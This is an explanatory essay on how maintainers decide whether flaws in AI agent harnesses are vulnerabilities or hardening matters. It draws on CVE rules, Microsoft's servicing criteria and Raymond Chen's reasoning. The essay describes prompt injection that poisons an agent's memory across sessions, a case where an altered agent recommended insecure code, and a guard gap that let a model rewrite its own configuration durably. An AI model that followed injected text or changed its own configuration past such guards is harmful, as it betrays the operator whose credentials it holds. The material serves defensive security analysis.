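# Security vulnerabilities and defense-in-depth hardening in software that runs AI agents

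## Agents, security boundaries and the meaning of a vulnerability

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a file editor. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. Harnesses have security flaws, and their maintainers have to classify each reported flaw as a vulnerability or as an opportunity for defense-in-depth hardening. A vulnerability lets an attacker violate a security policy, usually by crossing a separation between parties that the maintainers have promised the software will enforce. Defense-in-depth hardening limits or slows an attacker who has already crossed such a separation. The classification affects whether a flaw gets a public identifier, who hears about it and how fast users install the fix.

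An imaginary coding agent has two flaws. The first is a mistake in the harness that lets a repository (a folder of source code with its history) make the agent run commands before the user has approved anything. Suppose a programmer installs the agent on a laptop, then downloads a stranger's repository and opens it. The stranger had no access to the laptop before, but can now do whatever the programmer can do on it.

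The other flaw is in the agent's log. The harness writes every command to a file so that somebody can later reconstruct what happened. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026), a study of the protections in coding agents, lists this kind of audit logging as one of ten security mechanisms and describes its purpose as later forensics. In the imaginary agent, any program already running under the programmer's account can rewrite the file to falsify the record.

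Most engineers would call only the repository flaw a vulnerability. Someone who controls the programmer's account can already read the files, use the saved passwords and replace the harness with a doctored copy, so editing the log helps that person hide but gives no new access. A careful team might still have the harness copy each entry to another machine. That would be hardening, and it could be very useful because investigators with an unaltered log have a better chance of finding the intruder.

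### The parts of an agent system

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loop between the two with a small repair job. The user provides a failing test. The model issues a tool call to run it, and the harness runs it in the shell and adds the output to the conversation. The model then issues calls to read a source file, make an edit and rerun the test, and the loop continues until everything passes. At each turn the harness sends the model the whole history: the standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier reasoning, every tool call and every result.

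The model in this loop only produces text. Harness code turns that text into effects on the laptop, so any check has to be in the harness or in the operating system beneath it. A guard is any such check between the model's request and its effect. It can be a filter, a permission rule, a prompt that asks the user, or a sandbox that confines what a program can reach. Harnesses vary widely in the guards they have. In Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system of roughly 100 lines, Barbaste and colleagues found little besides limits on cost and the number of steps. OpenAI's Codex has policy rules, a language model that reviews approvals, and operating-system sandboxes on three platforms.

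The shared history also matters for security because a file from a stranger's repository reaches the model in the same stream as the user's request. Engineers call it prompt injection when the model treats text from an untrusted source as instructions.

Mini-SWE-Agent gives its model a single tool, a shell, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43. The number of tools is a poor measure of an agent's power, because a shell alone can do nearly everything that the user's account can do. The credentials behind the tools matter more. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code drives a browser with the user's logged-in sessions and connects to outside services under the user's identity. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) contrasts this with the principle, published by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, that a program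 should start with no access and receive only the privileges its job requires. Coding agents routinely violate this principle, because once installed they have the files, credentials and network access of the person who runs them. They also process text from strangers while holding that access.

In security engineering, a principal is a party whose actions the software authorizes or refuses. One principal is the operator, who installs and configures the agent and whose privileges the agent uses. On a laptop, the operator is normally also the user. A plugin can be a principal, and so can the model, because the harness may refuse the model's requests. Each principal affects different parts of the system. The model provider trains the model, a development team writes the harness, plugin authors add tools, and the operator supplies the credentials.

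Configuration has more varied sources. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks the organization's settings for Claude Code first and the user's command-line settings for one session second, with project files further down. A user can write some of those files, but Anthropic notes that a shared project may come with a settings file, which someone else will have written. The organization's values override the rest, although Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes a few security-sensitive exceptions in which a stricter value from a lower level still applies.

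A harness therefore needs a way to decide how much of a repository's own configuration to accept. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* calls this mechanism project trust. The harness accepts or rejects the settings, instructions and executable resources that came with a project depending on whether the project is marked as trusted. The repository flaw in the imaginary agent is a failure of project trust.

Memory files carry text from one session to the next, and they too have several authors. Claude Code loads instructions written by the user and notes the model wrote for itself, and it can also read a repository's instruction file. Anthropic treats their contents as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action whatever the model decides, a user has to use a hook, which is code that the harness runs before a tool call. A line in a memory file that forbids deleting anything is therefore a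 request that the model can ignore. If it does, the agent has behaved badly, but an attacker has not necessarily crossed a security boundary.

All this software also changes quickly, so a written account of what a harness protects can go out of date within a month. Ben Sghaier and colleagues followed five open-source harnesses and counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. Bug fixes made up roughly 30% of development effort.

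### The CVE definition, piece by piece

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program is an international, voluntary effort to catalog publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. A CVE ID is the public identifier for one vulnerability, which lets different parties share information about the same flaw without confusion. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organization that may assign CVE IDs within an agreed scope, often a supplier covering its own products. An advisory is a supplier's public notice of a vulnerability that lists the affected and fixed versions.

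CNAs share a definition of a vulnerability, given in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The first half describes "one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second half describes conditions or behaviors that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The definition has four parts, and applying them to the two flaws in the imaginary agent gives different results.

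A **weakness** is a mistake or shortcoming in the product. Both flaws meet this criterion, because the harness follows a repository's instructions too early and keeps its log where any of the user's programs can write to it. The criterion excludes very little, since almost any design has something an engineer could call weak.

**Exploitability** is whether an attacker can use the weakness. An error in code that no input can reach is not exploitable. The repository flaw clearly is, since the attacker only needs a programmer to open a folder. The log flaw is also exploitable, but only by an attacker who is already running programs in the account.

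The **impact** has to be on confidentiality (who can read something), integrity (who can change it) or availability (whether it works when people need it). The first half of the definition is wider than common usage. A forged log entry damages the integrity of the log, so someone who stopped reading at the semicolon could reasonably conclude that the log flaw is a vulnerability.

The two cases differ in **policy**. An explicit policy is a written one, such as a statement in the manual that commands from a repository will not run until the user trusts it. An implicit policy is an unwritten expectation. Even if the manual didn't cover the subject, hardly anybody would accept that opening a folder gives the folder's author control of the laptop. Nobody has a comparable expectation about the log, because on an ordinary desktop system a user's programs may change that user's files, including the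 log.

The answer would be different if the supplier promised in the manual that the user's own programs could not alter the log, perhaps because a separate account wrote it. Tampering would then violate an explicit policy. Whether a flaw is a vulnerability therefore depends partly on the code and partly on what the supplier has promised or what users can reasonably assume. The CVE Program's guidance to CNAs allows for this, since its examples of security impact include more access for an attacker, less availability of the target, and any other violation of policy.

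The implicit half is the difficult one for agents. People's expectations of user accounts and web pages have settled over decades of use, but their expectations of agents are much newer, and a supplier can contradict them outright. For example, Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems* states that extracting a service's system prompt is not a vulnerability, although some developers might assume that the prompt is secret.

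### Boundaries and the promise to repair them

A security boundary is the place where software enforces a security policy. In February 2007, Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich gave a definition that others still quote. His article *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries* describes a boundary as a wall that "code and data can't pass without the authorization of a security policy". His example was two user accounts on one Windows machine. Neither user should be able to read or change the other's data, or make the other run code, without permission. Any way around that policy is a security bug in Windows or in another supplier's code.

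Russinovich wrote mainly about what did not count as a security boundary. Windows Vista had introduced User Account Control (UAC), which asks for consent before a program receives administrator rights. For convenience, an administrator's approved programs ran in the same account as that person's other programs, so an unapproved program could alter code or data that an approved one would later load. Because the design allowed this, Russinovich concluded that such avenues of attack, "regardless of ease or scope, are not security bugs". Microsoft shipped UAC anyway because it wanted people to stop running with administrator rights all day and developers to write software for users without those rights. Softpedia reported that, according to Russinovich, Microsoft would have liked UAC to be a boundary, but the drawbacks, including breaking old programs, were too great.

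Microsoft has since turned this reasoning into a policy, which is probably the best-known written form of the distinction. In its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, first published in 2018, Microsoft asks two questions about each report:

1. Does the flaw violate the goal or intent of a security boundary or a security feature?
2. Is it severe enough to meet the bar for servicing?

Servicing means releasing a security update or formal guidance, usually on the second Tuesday of the month. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to service the flaw in supported versions where that is commercially reasonable. If either answer is no, Microsoft by default considers the flaw for the next version of Windows, though it may make exceptions. Microsoft rates severity using its *Vulnerability Severity Classification for Windows* and assigns the higher class to a flaw that can combine with intended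 behavior to produce a worse result.

The boundary question depends on how Microsoft has classified the protection that failed:

| Category | Example | Security goal | Promise about repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security boundary | Separation between users | One user cannot access or tamper with another's code and data without authorization | Microsoft intends to service flaws that meet the severity bar |
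| Security feature | BitLocker disk encryption | Nobody can obtain the encrypted data while the device is off | Microsoft intends to service flaws that meet the severity bar |
| Defense-in-depth feature | User Account Control | No unwanted system-wide changes without an administrator's consent | No servicing by default; a later version may contain a fix |

A security feature builds on the security boundaries and is supposed to be robust against a particular threat, with no design limitation that prevents it from meeting that goal. A defense-in-depth feature may have such limitations. The two can have almost identical purposes, so a researcher can't tell from a protection's purpose whether Microsoft promises to service it. For example, Windows Defender Application Control and AppLocker both restrict which programs may run, but Microsoft promises to service only the former, and it excludes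 bypasses that need administrator rights or rely on programs the policy already permits.

Microsoft justifies the weaker promise by arguing that bypassing a defense-in-depth feature poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker must first get in through a flaw in a real boundary or by another technique, such as tricking a person. This is persuasive for measures like address space layout randomization, which hides where things sit in memory and only hinders someone who already has a memory error to exploit. It is less persuasive for UAC, because attackers commonly trick people into running a program, and the consent prompt may then be the main remaining obstacle.

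In a case similar to the log flaw, the same Microsoft document lists the step from administrator to kernel (the core of the operating system) as a non-boundary, because administrators can already switch off security features and uninstall updates. Reaching the kernel gives an attacker with those powers little that Windows could realistically withhold. Microsoft also counts a component as a boundary only if it has explicitly named it as one, so it doesn't have to argue over every boundary that a researcher thinks exists.

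A vendor can decline to service a flaw without denying that it is a vulnerability. Microsoft refers to a "vulnerability or bypass" in defense-in-depth features even though it services neither by default, and it pays bounties for flaws in many of these features. Microsoft uses its criteria to decide what to repair and how soon, while the CVE definition determines what belongs in a catalog. The answers often coincide, but "will not be serviced" does not necessarily mean that a flaw is harmless, or even that it is not a vulnerability.

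### Who decides that a boundary exists

Some people dislike how much this scheme leaves to the supplier. *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, quotes Crispin Cowan's description of how Microsoft uses the term "security boundary", which in practice has come to mean a trust boundary that the company has defended robustly for a long time. Shostack, who trains engineers and prefers the term "trust boundary", objects to the idea that a boundary exists only once a company commits to defending it. He would rather a company commit to whatever boundary it defines, and publicly abandon it if it proves to be no good.

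Administrator protection, the intended successor to UAC, supports the objection. Windows now gives an approved program administrator rights through a hidden, separate account and removes those rights when the program ends. This fixes the weakness Russinovich described in 2007, when approved and unapproved programs shared an account. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* accordingly promised a new security boundary and fixes for any reported security bugs, and Microsoft also called the feature a security boundary when addressing Windows developers. But when the feature began rolling out in August 2026, Microsoft's release notes, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), said it was "not classified as a formal security boundary" and described it as hardening Windows against attempts to gain higher privileges.

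The notes still describe the separate profile as making those attacks harder. But under the servicing criteria, a bypass of the feature no longer guarantees a security update by itself. Microsoft withdrew the promise publicly, as Shostack would want, but without explanation and in one sentence of a long list of changes to the taskbar and Start menu.

The older Windows boundaries help only partly with the coding agent on the laptop. The separation between users keeps other people's accounts out of the programmer's files, but it does not separate the programmer from the agent. The harness ordinarily runs under the programmer's account, so Windows treats a command the agent runs because of a stranger's text the same as one the programmer typed.

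The same August update contains two early attempts to change that. One is a container that restricts the files, network and interface available to coding agents and to code that models write. Microsoft describes it as a "lightweight boundary", but that description does not add it to the servicing criteria. The other, still in preview, lets authorized components attach an agent identifier to a process, and Windows passes the identifier on to every process that the agent starts. An operating system with that information could begin to treat the agent as a separate principal.

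## The test of what an attacker gains

The log flaw in the imaginary agent seems minor because anyone who can use it already controls the programmer's account. Engineers apply the same reasoning to other reports by comparing what an attacker can do without the flaw and with it. The comparison has three steps:

1. List everything the attacker can already do by permitted means.
2. List what the flaw adds.
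3. Ask whether any of the additions is both new and forbidden by the security policy.

"Permitted" means the software is designed to allow the action. A thief with the programmer's password has no right to read the programmer's files, but the operating system will open them, so reading them goes on the first list.

### Writing the test with sets

Let S be the attacker's starting access, written as a set of actions. Let R(S) be everything reachable from S. To build it, take the actions in S, add every further action they make possible by permitted means, and repeat until there is nothing left to add. If f is the action that the flaw directly allows, the attacker's gain G is

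G = R(S ∪ {f}) \ R(S)

The symbol ∪ joins two sets, and \ removes from the first set anything that is also in the second. Let P be the set of actions that the policy forbids this attacker to take. The flaw is a vulnerability if G and P share at least one action, written G ∩ P ≠ ∅.

For the repository flaw, S is the ability to publish a repository. R(S) does not include running commands on the programmer's laptop. The flaw adds that ability, which lets the stranger reach the programmer's files and saved passwords, and the policy plainly forbids this. For the log flaw, S is the ability to run a program in the programmer's account. R(S) already includes editing the log, so the flaw adds nothing and G is empty.

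The set P matters because an attacker can gain something real without breaking any rule, for example by extracting the system prompt from one of Microsoft's AI services.

The first list has to contain R(S) because listing only S makes many harmless findings look serious. In September 2024 the Microsoft engineer Raymond Chen described a report of a way to run code inside another Windows program by sending it forged notifications. The method required permission to write to the program's memory. Chen called the rest of the method "style points". Anybody with that permission can already take over the program by simpler means, so running code was in R(S). If the first list contained only "write to the program's memory", running code would wrongly look like a gain.

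The second list has to be equally thorough, or it will understate the harm. The repository flaw directly lets the stranger run only one command, so it might seem trivial if the list leaves out what that command could reach.

The CVE Program has a similar rule, 4.1.2, which says CNAs should not classify a behavior as a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, such as an increase in access for an attacker. This is a recommendation, so a CNA can depart from it. Lost availability also counts as a security impact, so the sets have to contain actions such as "make the machine restart" as well as things an attacker can read or change. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a CNA for a family of programming languages, has a checklist based on the same idea. Its questions include whether the attacker gains something they shouldn't have access to and whether the flaw violates a security property. The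 foundation treats a function's crash on invalid input as an ordinary bug unless someone can trigger it across a trust boundary.

### Chen's airtight hatchway

Chen has worked on Windows for more than 30 years and has made this argument on his blog since at least May 2006, when he wrote that behavior can't be a security hole if it results from a setting only administrators can change. He discusses many such reports under one title, a line from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. *No, You Are Not Getting a CVE for That* (2025), on wiert.me, quotes the exchange, in which Ford has thought of an escape that would only work from the other side of a hatchway that has just sealed behind him and Arthur.

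*It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (Chen, 2026) discusses a report that an attacker could disable two security features by editing the Windows registry, a database of settings. Only an administrator can edit those particular settings, which exist to define the security policy. Chen compares the report to calling a lock insecure because someone inside the room can open the door. He also mentions science-fiction films in which the hero sneaks into the enemy base and turns off its shields. The flaw there is in whatever was supposed to protect the switch, so an investigator should look at how the hero got in.

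When a report is unclear, Chen asks who the attacker is, who the victim is and what the attacker has gained. *Dubious security vulnerability* (Chen, 2025) applies these questions to a program that crashed after an elaborate series of mouse and keyboard actions. The attacker and the victim were the same person, who gained nothing because they could have closed the program with one click. A February 2026 post reaches the same conclusion about a program that opened any file its user named. "Information disclosure" means *unauthorized* disclosure, and Windows still checked whether the user had permission to open each file.

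In a January 2023 post, Chen discussed a researcher's finding that a local administrator could sign in to a machine as a domain user (someone whose account a company manages across its network) without knowing the password. The sign-in worked only on that machine. Chen pointed out that the domain user's powers there were a subset of the administrator's, so "nothing was gained". If other computers had accepted the sign-in, the administrator would have gained access to them.

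One researcher objected to this kind of reasoning, saying that administrator rights are trivial to obtain and that nearly all malware obtains them early on. Chen answered that a program cannot defend itself against a compromised administrator, who can disable its defenses. So the researcher's objection is a reason to worry about how malware gets administrator rights, but it doesn't show that the program in the report is at fault.

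### One memory file and three attackers

Suppose that the imaginary agent loads a memory file at the start of every session without checking who wrote it. The file is in a folder that every account on the machine can write to. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on the attacker:

| Attacker | Already possible | What the unchecked file adds | Vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account's owner | Run any program in the account and give the agent any instruction | Nothing | No |
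| Another user of the machine | Run programs in a separate account | Influence over an agent that holds the owner's files and credentials | Yes |
| The author of a web page that the agent reads | Put text in front of the agent in one session | Influence over later sessions | Probably, depending on the policy |

Chen described a case similar to the owner's in another January 2023 post. A researcher had shown that editing a configuration file in a user's own folder could make a program run a command. Only that user or an administrator could edit the file, and either could more easily have added a command to the programs that start when the user signs in. The same reasoning covers malware already running in the owner's account, and the project behind the open-source agent OpenClaw applies it to the agent's memory files.

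Another user of the machine starts with much less access. Windows and other desktop systems are meant to keep users out of each other's files, but this attacker can use the memory file to steer an agent that can open the other user's files. This is less reliable than steering an ordinary program, because the model might ignore the instructions in the file. But an attacker who can try again at every session doesn't need the attack to work every time.

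Claude Code had a real flaw of this kind, but it involved a settings file, which the harness enforces, rather than a memory file, which only advises the model. According to the CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-35603, versions before 2.1.75 on Windows loaded machine-wide settings without checking who owned the folder. Any user could create that folder, so someone with an ordinary account could supply settings for everyone else who launched Claude Code on the machine. According to the record, the flaw has a medium severity score of 5.4 out of 10, and the attack required a shared computer and a victim who started the program afterwards. An attacker would have gained nothing on a laptop with only one account.

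The web author has no account on the machine. If the agent saves part of the author's page as a note, that text will return in later sessions, when the user may be working on something unrelated. The author clearly gains from this, but it is less clear that the policy forbids it, because few users have settled expectations about what an agent should remember. Still, most people would be surprised to learn that a stranger could leave standing instructions for their agent, so an implicit policy against it seems reasonable.

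The loading code is the same for all three attackers, but the web author's text gets into the file only because the agent saved it. By Chen's reasoning about the shield switch, the maintainers should look first at repairing what the agent is allowed to save. Checking ownership when the file loads would stop the other user but not the web author, because the agent writes the note under the owner's account.

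So nobody can tell from the code alone whether loading the file unchecked is a vulnerability. It is one if at least one realistic attacker could use it to gain something they aren't allowed to have, even if most people who could edit the file would gain nothing.

### When access lasts longer

The sets so far don't account for time. An attacker who can read the programmer's files for ten minutes has less access than one who can read them for a year, but "read the files" is the same entry in both sets. The simplest correction is to attach a time to each action, so that reading the files today and reading them next month are separate entries.

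This correction often leaves the answer unchanged. An attacker whose code runs once in an ordinary desktop account can usually arrange for it to run again, because the account allows programs to start automatically. Next month's access is therefore already in R(S). The correction matters more for an attacker whose access would have ended, such as the web author or a program in a temporary sandbox.

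People can disagree about this, as a case involving Claude Code shows. Researchers at Cisco found that code from an untrusted repository could alter the agent's memory and settings once the user approved installing the repository's dependencies. The changes affected every project and survived a reboot. In the version they tested, the harness loaded the first 200 lines of the memory files into the system prompt. The altered agent recommended storing a secret key directly in shared source code, without warning that this was unsafe.

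Anthropic told Cisco that it considers the user on the machine fully trusted, and that it intentionally lets scripts running as the user change settings and memories. It also said that users are responsible for vetting the dependencies they install. This seems right on the question of access alone. Code running in the programmer's account could have inserted the secret key into the source files itself, and it had other ways to survive a reboot.

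*Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, an article from the security organization OWASP, calls the finding a vulnerability. It was written by a co-lead of OWASP's work on memory poisoning who also took part in the Cisco research. The article stresses that a single action could shape the model's behavior across later sessions and projects. That is a good reason to protect memory files, since a user may trust advice from an agent more than an unexplained change to the code. But for an attacker who already controls the account, this persistence just makes harm more convenient, and the test measures only whether the harm was possible before.

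Anthropic changed Claude Code anyway, and from version 2.1.50 it no longer puts user memories in the system prompt. Cisco said this significantly reduced the problem. In April, Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) described the method as recently disclosed and fixed.

### Chained flaws

Attackers often combine flaws, and it isn't obvious what to put in S when the second flaw is useful only after the first. In a January 2024 post, Chen describes a researcher who reported that an attacker could take over a program by changing an address stored in its memory. When Chen objected that this already required control of the program, the researcher said a real attacker would first find another flaw that allowed writing to memory. Chen replied that the other flaw would then be the real vulnerability, because it would let the attacker in and already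 be enough to take over the program.

A flaw can be a vulnerability even if an attacker needs another flaw first. Suppose an attacker uses one flaw to take control of a program inside a sandbox, and a second flaw, in the sandbox itself, lets that program read the rest of the disk. If the supplier promised that the sandbox would protect the disk, the second flaw is a vulnerability in its own right, because the first did not give the attacker access to the disk. The engineer should put everything that the first flaw made reachable into the starting set, and then check whether the second flaw adds anything forbidden.

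Some pairs are harder to assess because testing each flaw alone would show no gain, although an attacker who used both could do serious damage. Under the CVE rules, CNAs should treat interdependent conditions as one vulnerability, which addresses part of this problem. The rules give the example of a memory error that occurs only after a number has grown too large for the space that holds it. If the two flaws are separate vulnerabilities that developers can fix independently, CNAs should assign separate IDs.

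Chen also accepted protections that apply once an attacker is through the hatchway. In a comment under the same post, he called measures such as address space layout randomization "secondary defenses" that reduce the impact of a vulnerability while developers still address the vulnerability itself. These defense-in-depth measures are useful largely because nobody knows which flaw an attacker will find first.

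### Administrators, the kernel and lost evidence

Microsoft does not count the step from administrator to kernel as crossing a security boundary, but attackers have considered it worth a great deal of effort. In *Lazarus and the FudModule Rootkit*, Vojtěšek reported for the security company Avast that the Lazarus Group, which is linked to North Korea, was exploiting a previously unknown flaw that allowed this step in AppLocker's Windows driver. Microsoft fixed the flaw (CVE-2024-21338) in February 2024. TechSpot reported that the group had used it since August 2023 and that Microsoft had known about it for six months before fixing it.

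The security firm Check Point Research describes this as a rare exception, in which an administrator-to-kernel flaw can count as crossing a boundary because attackers are actively exploiting it. That is hard to reconcile with the test, because although exploitation is a strong reason to repair a flaw quickly, it doesn't change what an administrator could do before or after using the flaw.

A better explanation may be that "an administrator can already do everything" was too coarse a description. According to SC Media's *Lazarus Group observed exploiting an admin-to-kernel Windows zero-day*, kernel access could let the attackers disrupt software, conceal signs of infection and disable telemetry, the records that security products use to detect intruders. An administrator can switch off many protections openly, but doing so may alert somebody. If switching them off unnoticed counts as a separate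 ability, the kernel flaw may have given the attackers that ability.

The same distinction applies to the imaginary agent's log. If the log is an ordinary file in the programmer's account, an intruder in that account can read the programmer's files and then erase the log entries, so reading the files without leaving a record is already in R(S). Now suppose the supplier copies each entry to another machine and promises that nobody using the laptop can alter the copy. Reading the files unrecorded is then no longer in R(S), so a flaw that let the intruder erase the copy would pass the test.

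If every small improvement in stealth counted as a forbidden gain, nearly every flaw would be a vulnerability, because almost any trick makes an attack slightly harder to detect. The CVE rules avoid this by recommending that CNAs not count the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability.

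### Attackers use non-boundaries anyway

Another, more practical objection to the test is that attackers use the non-boundaries anyway, as they do with User Account Control (UAC). In January 2026 Google Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, noted that a public collection lists 81 techniques for getting around UAC and that malware regularly uses known ones. Some still work on the latest version of Windows 11. Malware that gains administrator rights this way harms the computer's owner even though it crosses no formal boundary.

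This is a strong argument for repairing such flaws, but a developer can repair a flaw without calling it a vulnerability. Chen did this in 2013 with a report that creating a certain file could force a machine to restart. He rejected the label because only administrators could create the file, and they could already shut the machine down. In the same sentence he thanked the researcher and wrote "we'll fix the problem". Anthropic's change to Claude Code's memory is similar. Microsoft has also closed some routes around UAC in major updates, although according to Project Zero it never officially acknowledges doing so.

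The reply is less satisfying when the label determines whether a flaw gets reported. The Project Zero researcher had known for years about a Windows behavior that might be used to bypass UAC. He had never found a practical way to exploit it, and he saw no point in reporting it because UAC was not a boundary. Then Microsoft built Administrator protection, which was supposed to be a boundary, and its design made the old behavior exploitable.

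He found nine ways around the new feature before its release, some of them long-standing UAC problems with public test cases. This time Microsoft assured him that it would fix them, and in a follow-up post from February 2026 he confirmed that it had fixed all nine. STAR Labs' *Windows Administrator Protection* (2026) lists another bypass, CVE-2026-42829, with a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. The older techniques gave an attacker the same thing as under UAC, administrator rights without the user's consent, but Microsoft had changed what it promised to prevent.

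## When untrusted text steers a privileged agent

Someone who writes a web page has no account on the programmer's laptop and can do little except put text in front of a model. But an agent that begins to follow that text is already working inside such an account, with the files, saved passwords and logged-in sessions that the operator gave it. Whether the attacker "already has privileged access" therefore depends on whether the engineer counts the page's writer or the agent as the attacker.

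Neither starting point works for every report. An engineer who always starts from the agent's access will dismiss nearly every report, because the operator's privileges already include most of what a flaw could add. Always starting from the author's access may lead the engineer to count every successful injection as a vulnerability, even one that only makes the agent write a silly summary.

### The confused deputy

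Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the same folder held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. That user had no permission to write to it, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the compiler destroyed the billing records.

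The user had no access to the file and gained the use of the compiler's access, which is what the test of an attacker's gain measures. The compiler's existing access is therefore no defense.

Hardy's remedy was to send permission along with the request. A user who names an output file also gives the compiler permission to write to it. The compiler uses that permission to write the output and its own permission to write the statistics. This works because the two writes happen at different places in the compiler's code, so a programmer can attach the correct permission to each.

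Applying the right person's permissions to each action is much harder with an agent. The user's request and a stranger's web page reach the model in one stream, and either or both may lead to the next tool call. The harness receives only the call, so it can't reliably determine whose permissions should apply. It can still limit which calls it accepts from the model, regardless of who prompted them.

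### The model as an untrusted principal

The maintainers of OpenClaw, the open-source agent, repaired a limit of this kind in 2026. The agent can change OpenClaw's configuration through a tool called gateway. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the tool checked each change against a denylist, a list of protected settings that blocked changes to those settings and permitted all others. Developers maintained the list by hand and didn't keep up with the new settings added to OpenClaw, so the model could change sensitive settings that were missing from the list.

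Those settings affected how OpenClaw ran commands, connected to the network, forwarded credentials and enforced the operator's policies. The changes could also survive a restart and so outlast the session in which the model read the attacker's text.

The maintainers of OpenClaw rated the flaw high, even though OpenClaw reserves the gateway tool for the agent's owner, who may change any setting. Someone applying Raymond Chen's reasoning about the airtight hatchway might close the report, because it seems to show only an owner using permissions they already have. The maintainers addressed this objection in the advisory. They wrote that OpenClaw's security model treats the language model as "not a trusted principal", and that the guard on the gateway tool is the explicit boundary between model and operator for lasting configuration changes.

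The sets from the earlier test make the disagreement precise. Let M be the actions that OpenClaw permits the model to take, and O those it permits the operator to take. Let f be the action of changing a protected setting, which is in O but not in M. An engineer who distrusts the model starts from S = M. The flaw then adds f, which the policy forbids the model to do, so the flaw is a vulnerability. An engineer who treats the model as the operator starts from S = O, and the gain is empty because f is already in R(O).

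With that second choice of S, the developers might have written the same repair, but as hardening against a model that makes mistakes, and they would have had no obvious reason to publish an advisory. The two versions differ only in whom the project decided to trust, since the code and the possible damage are identical.

The test uses R(M), everything reachable from M, so its result depends on what other tools the agent has. If an operator gives the agent an unrestricted shell, the model can probably edit the configuration file directly, in which case f was already reachable and the incomplete list added little. The flaw matters more where the agent can call the gateway tool but has no shell, or has one confined to a sandbox. Maintainers can't know how each user has set up the software, so it seems reasonable to classify the flaw by the installations in which the guard should have held.

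Version 2026.4.23 replaced the denylist with an allowlist. The agent can now change only a narrow group of prompt and model settings and the settings that control how it responds to mentions. OpenClaw rejects any other change. The allowlist fails closed, so if a developer adds a setting and forgets to update the list, the agent can't change that setting, whereas under the denylist it could have. This is less convenient for owners, who can no longer have the agent change network settings through this tool.

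The database classifies the flaw as missing authorization (CWE-862). The advisory mentions prompt injection only as one way an attacker might gain control of the model.

### Whether prompt injection is itself a vulnerability

That classification fits the view that prompt injection is a delivery method, like a phishing email, and that the vulnerability is whatever the injected text can reach. Others think a product that follows instructions in untrusted text is flawed regardless of the consequences.

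People who hold the stricter view can point to CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, in the Common Weakness Enumeration. This catalog lists types of mistake, while the CVE catalog lists individual flaws. CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing a user's input from the developer's directives. Its parent entry is CWE-77, command injection, in which a program passes outside text to something that will execute it.

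But a weakness is only one part of the CVE definition, and almost any agent that reads the web has this one. The entry also includes a caution about classifying indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants the text in material that the product fetches, such as a web page or an email. The root cause may then be a different weakness, because the product built its prompt from a source it should not have trusted. So CWE-1427 may not be the right entry for the kind of injection that most concerns people who run agents.

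Hardly anyone would dispute some of the flaws that organizations have filed under CWE-1427. A listing from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, describes a flaw in the code-hosting service GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. GCVE, another vulnerability database, lists a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools that might let a remote attacker run code on the agent's host without the human consent the software normally required. One can explain both flaws without mentioning a model, since an outsider could read a private record or run code that nobody had approved.

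NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* goes further. It describes a model as a mathematical artifact and argues that the vulnerabilities are in the software that loads and runs it. NVIDIA says many proposed CVEs for models are bugs in the surrounding application, while tampered weights and poisoned datasets are mostly supply-chain problems that other mechanisms track better. That leaves statistical behavior, such as memorizing training data or giving way to adversarial input, which NVIDIA does not consider a vulnerability under the CVE definition.

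For any candidate for an ID, NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an ID would help users find and repair it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, because any model with unrestricted access is open to the same families of attack, and an ID would only restate this.

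Its main analogy is SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an application's input. The database runs the commands as designed, and the fault lies with the application that let them through. The analogy is imperfect because developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. No equally reliable separation exists for language models, and CWE-1427 notes that a model often cannot tell which language in a prompt is malicious. Application developers therefore can't rely on cleaning the input, but they can restrict what the model is able to do after malicious input has steered it, as OpenClaw did, so NVIDIA's advice about where to make repairs still seems right.

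The claim that all models share the problem is weaker. If a new version of a model resists an attack that works on the old one, a CVE ID is a convenient way to tell people still running the old weights. NVIDIA accepts something similar in one case, allowing that a model may warrant a CVE if an attacker deliberately poisoned its training data to plant a hidden trigger. That compromise is specific to particular weight files, so it can be tracked. The CVE definition does not exclude models either. If a supplier promised that its model would never follow instructions in retrieved text, that promise would be an explicit policy that an attacker could violate.

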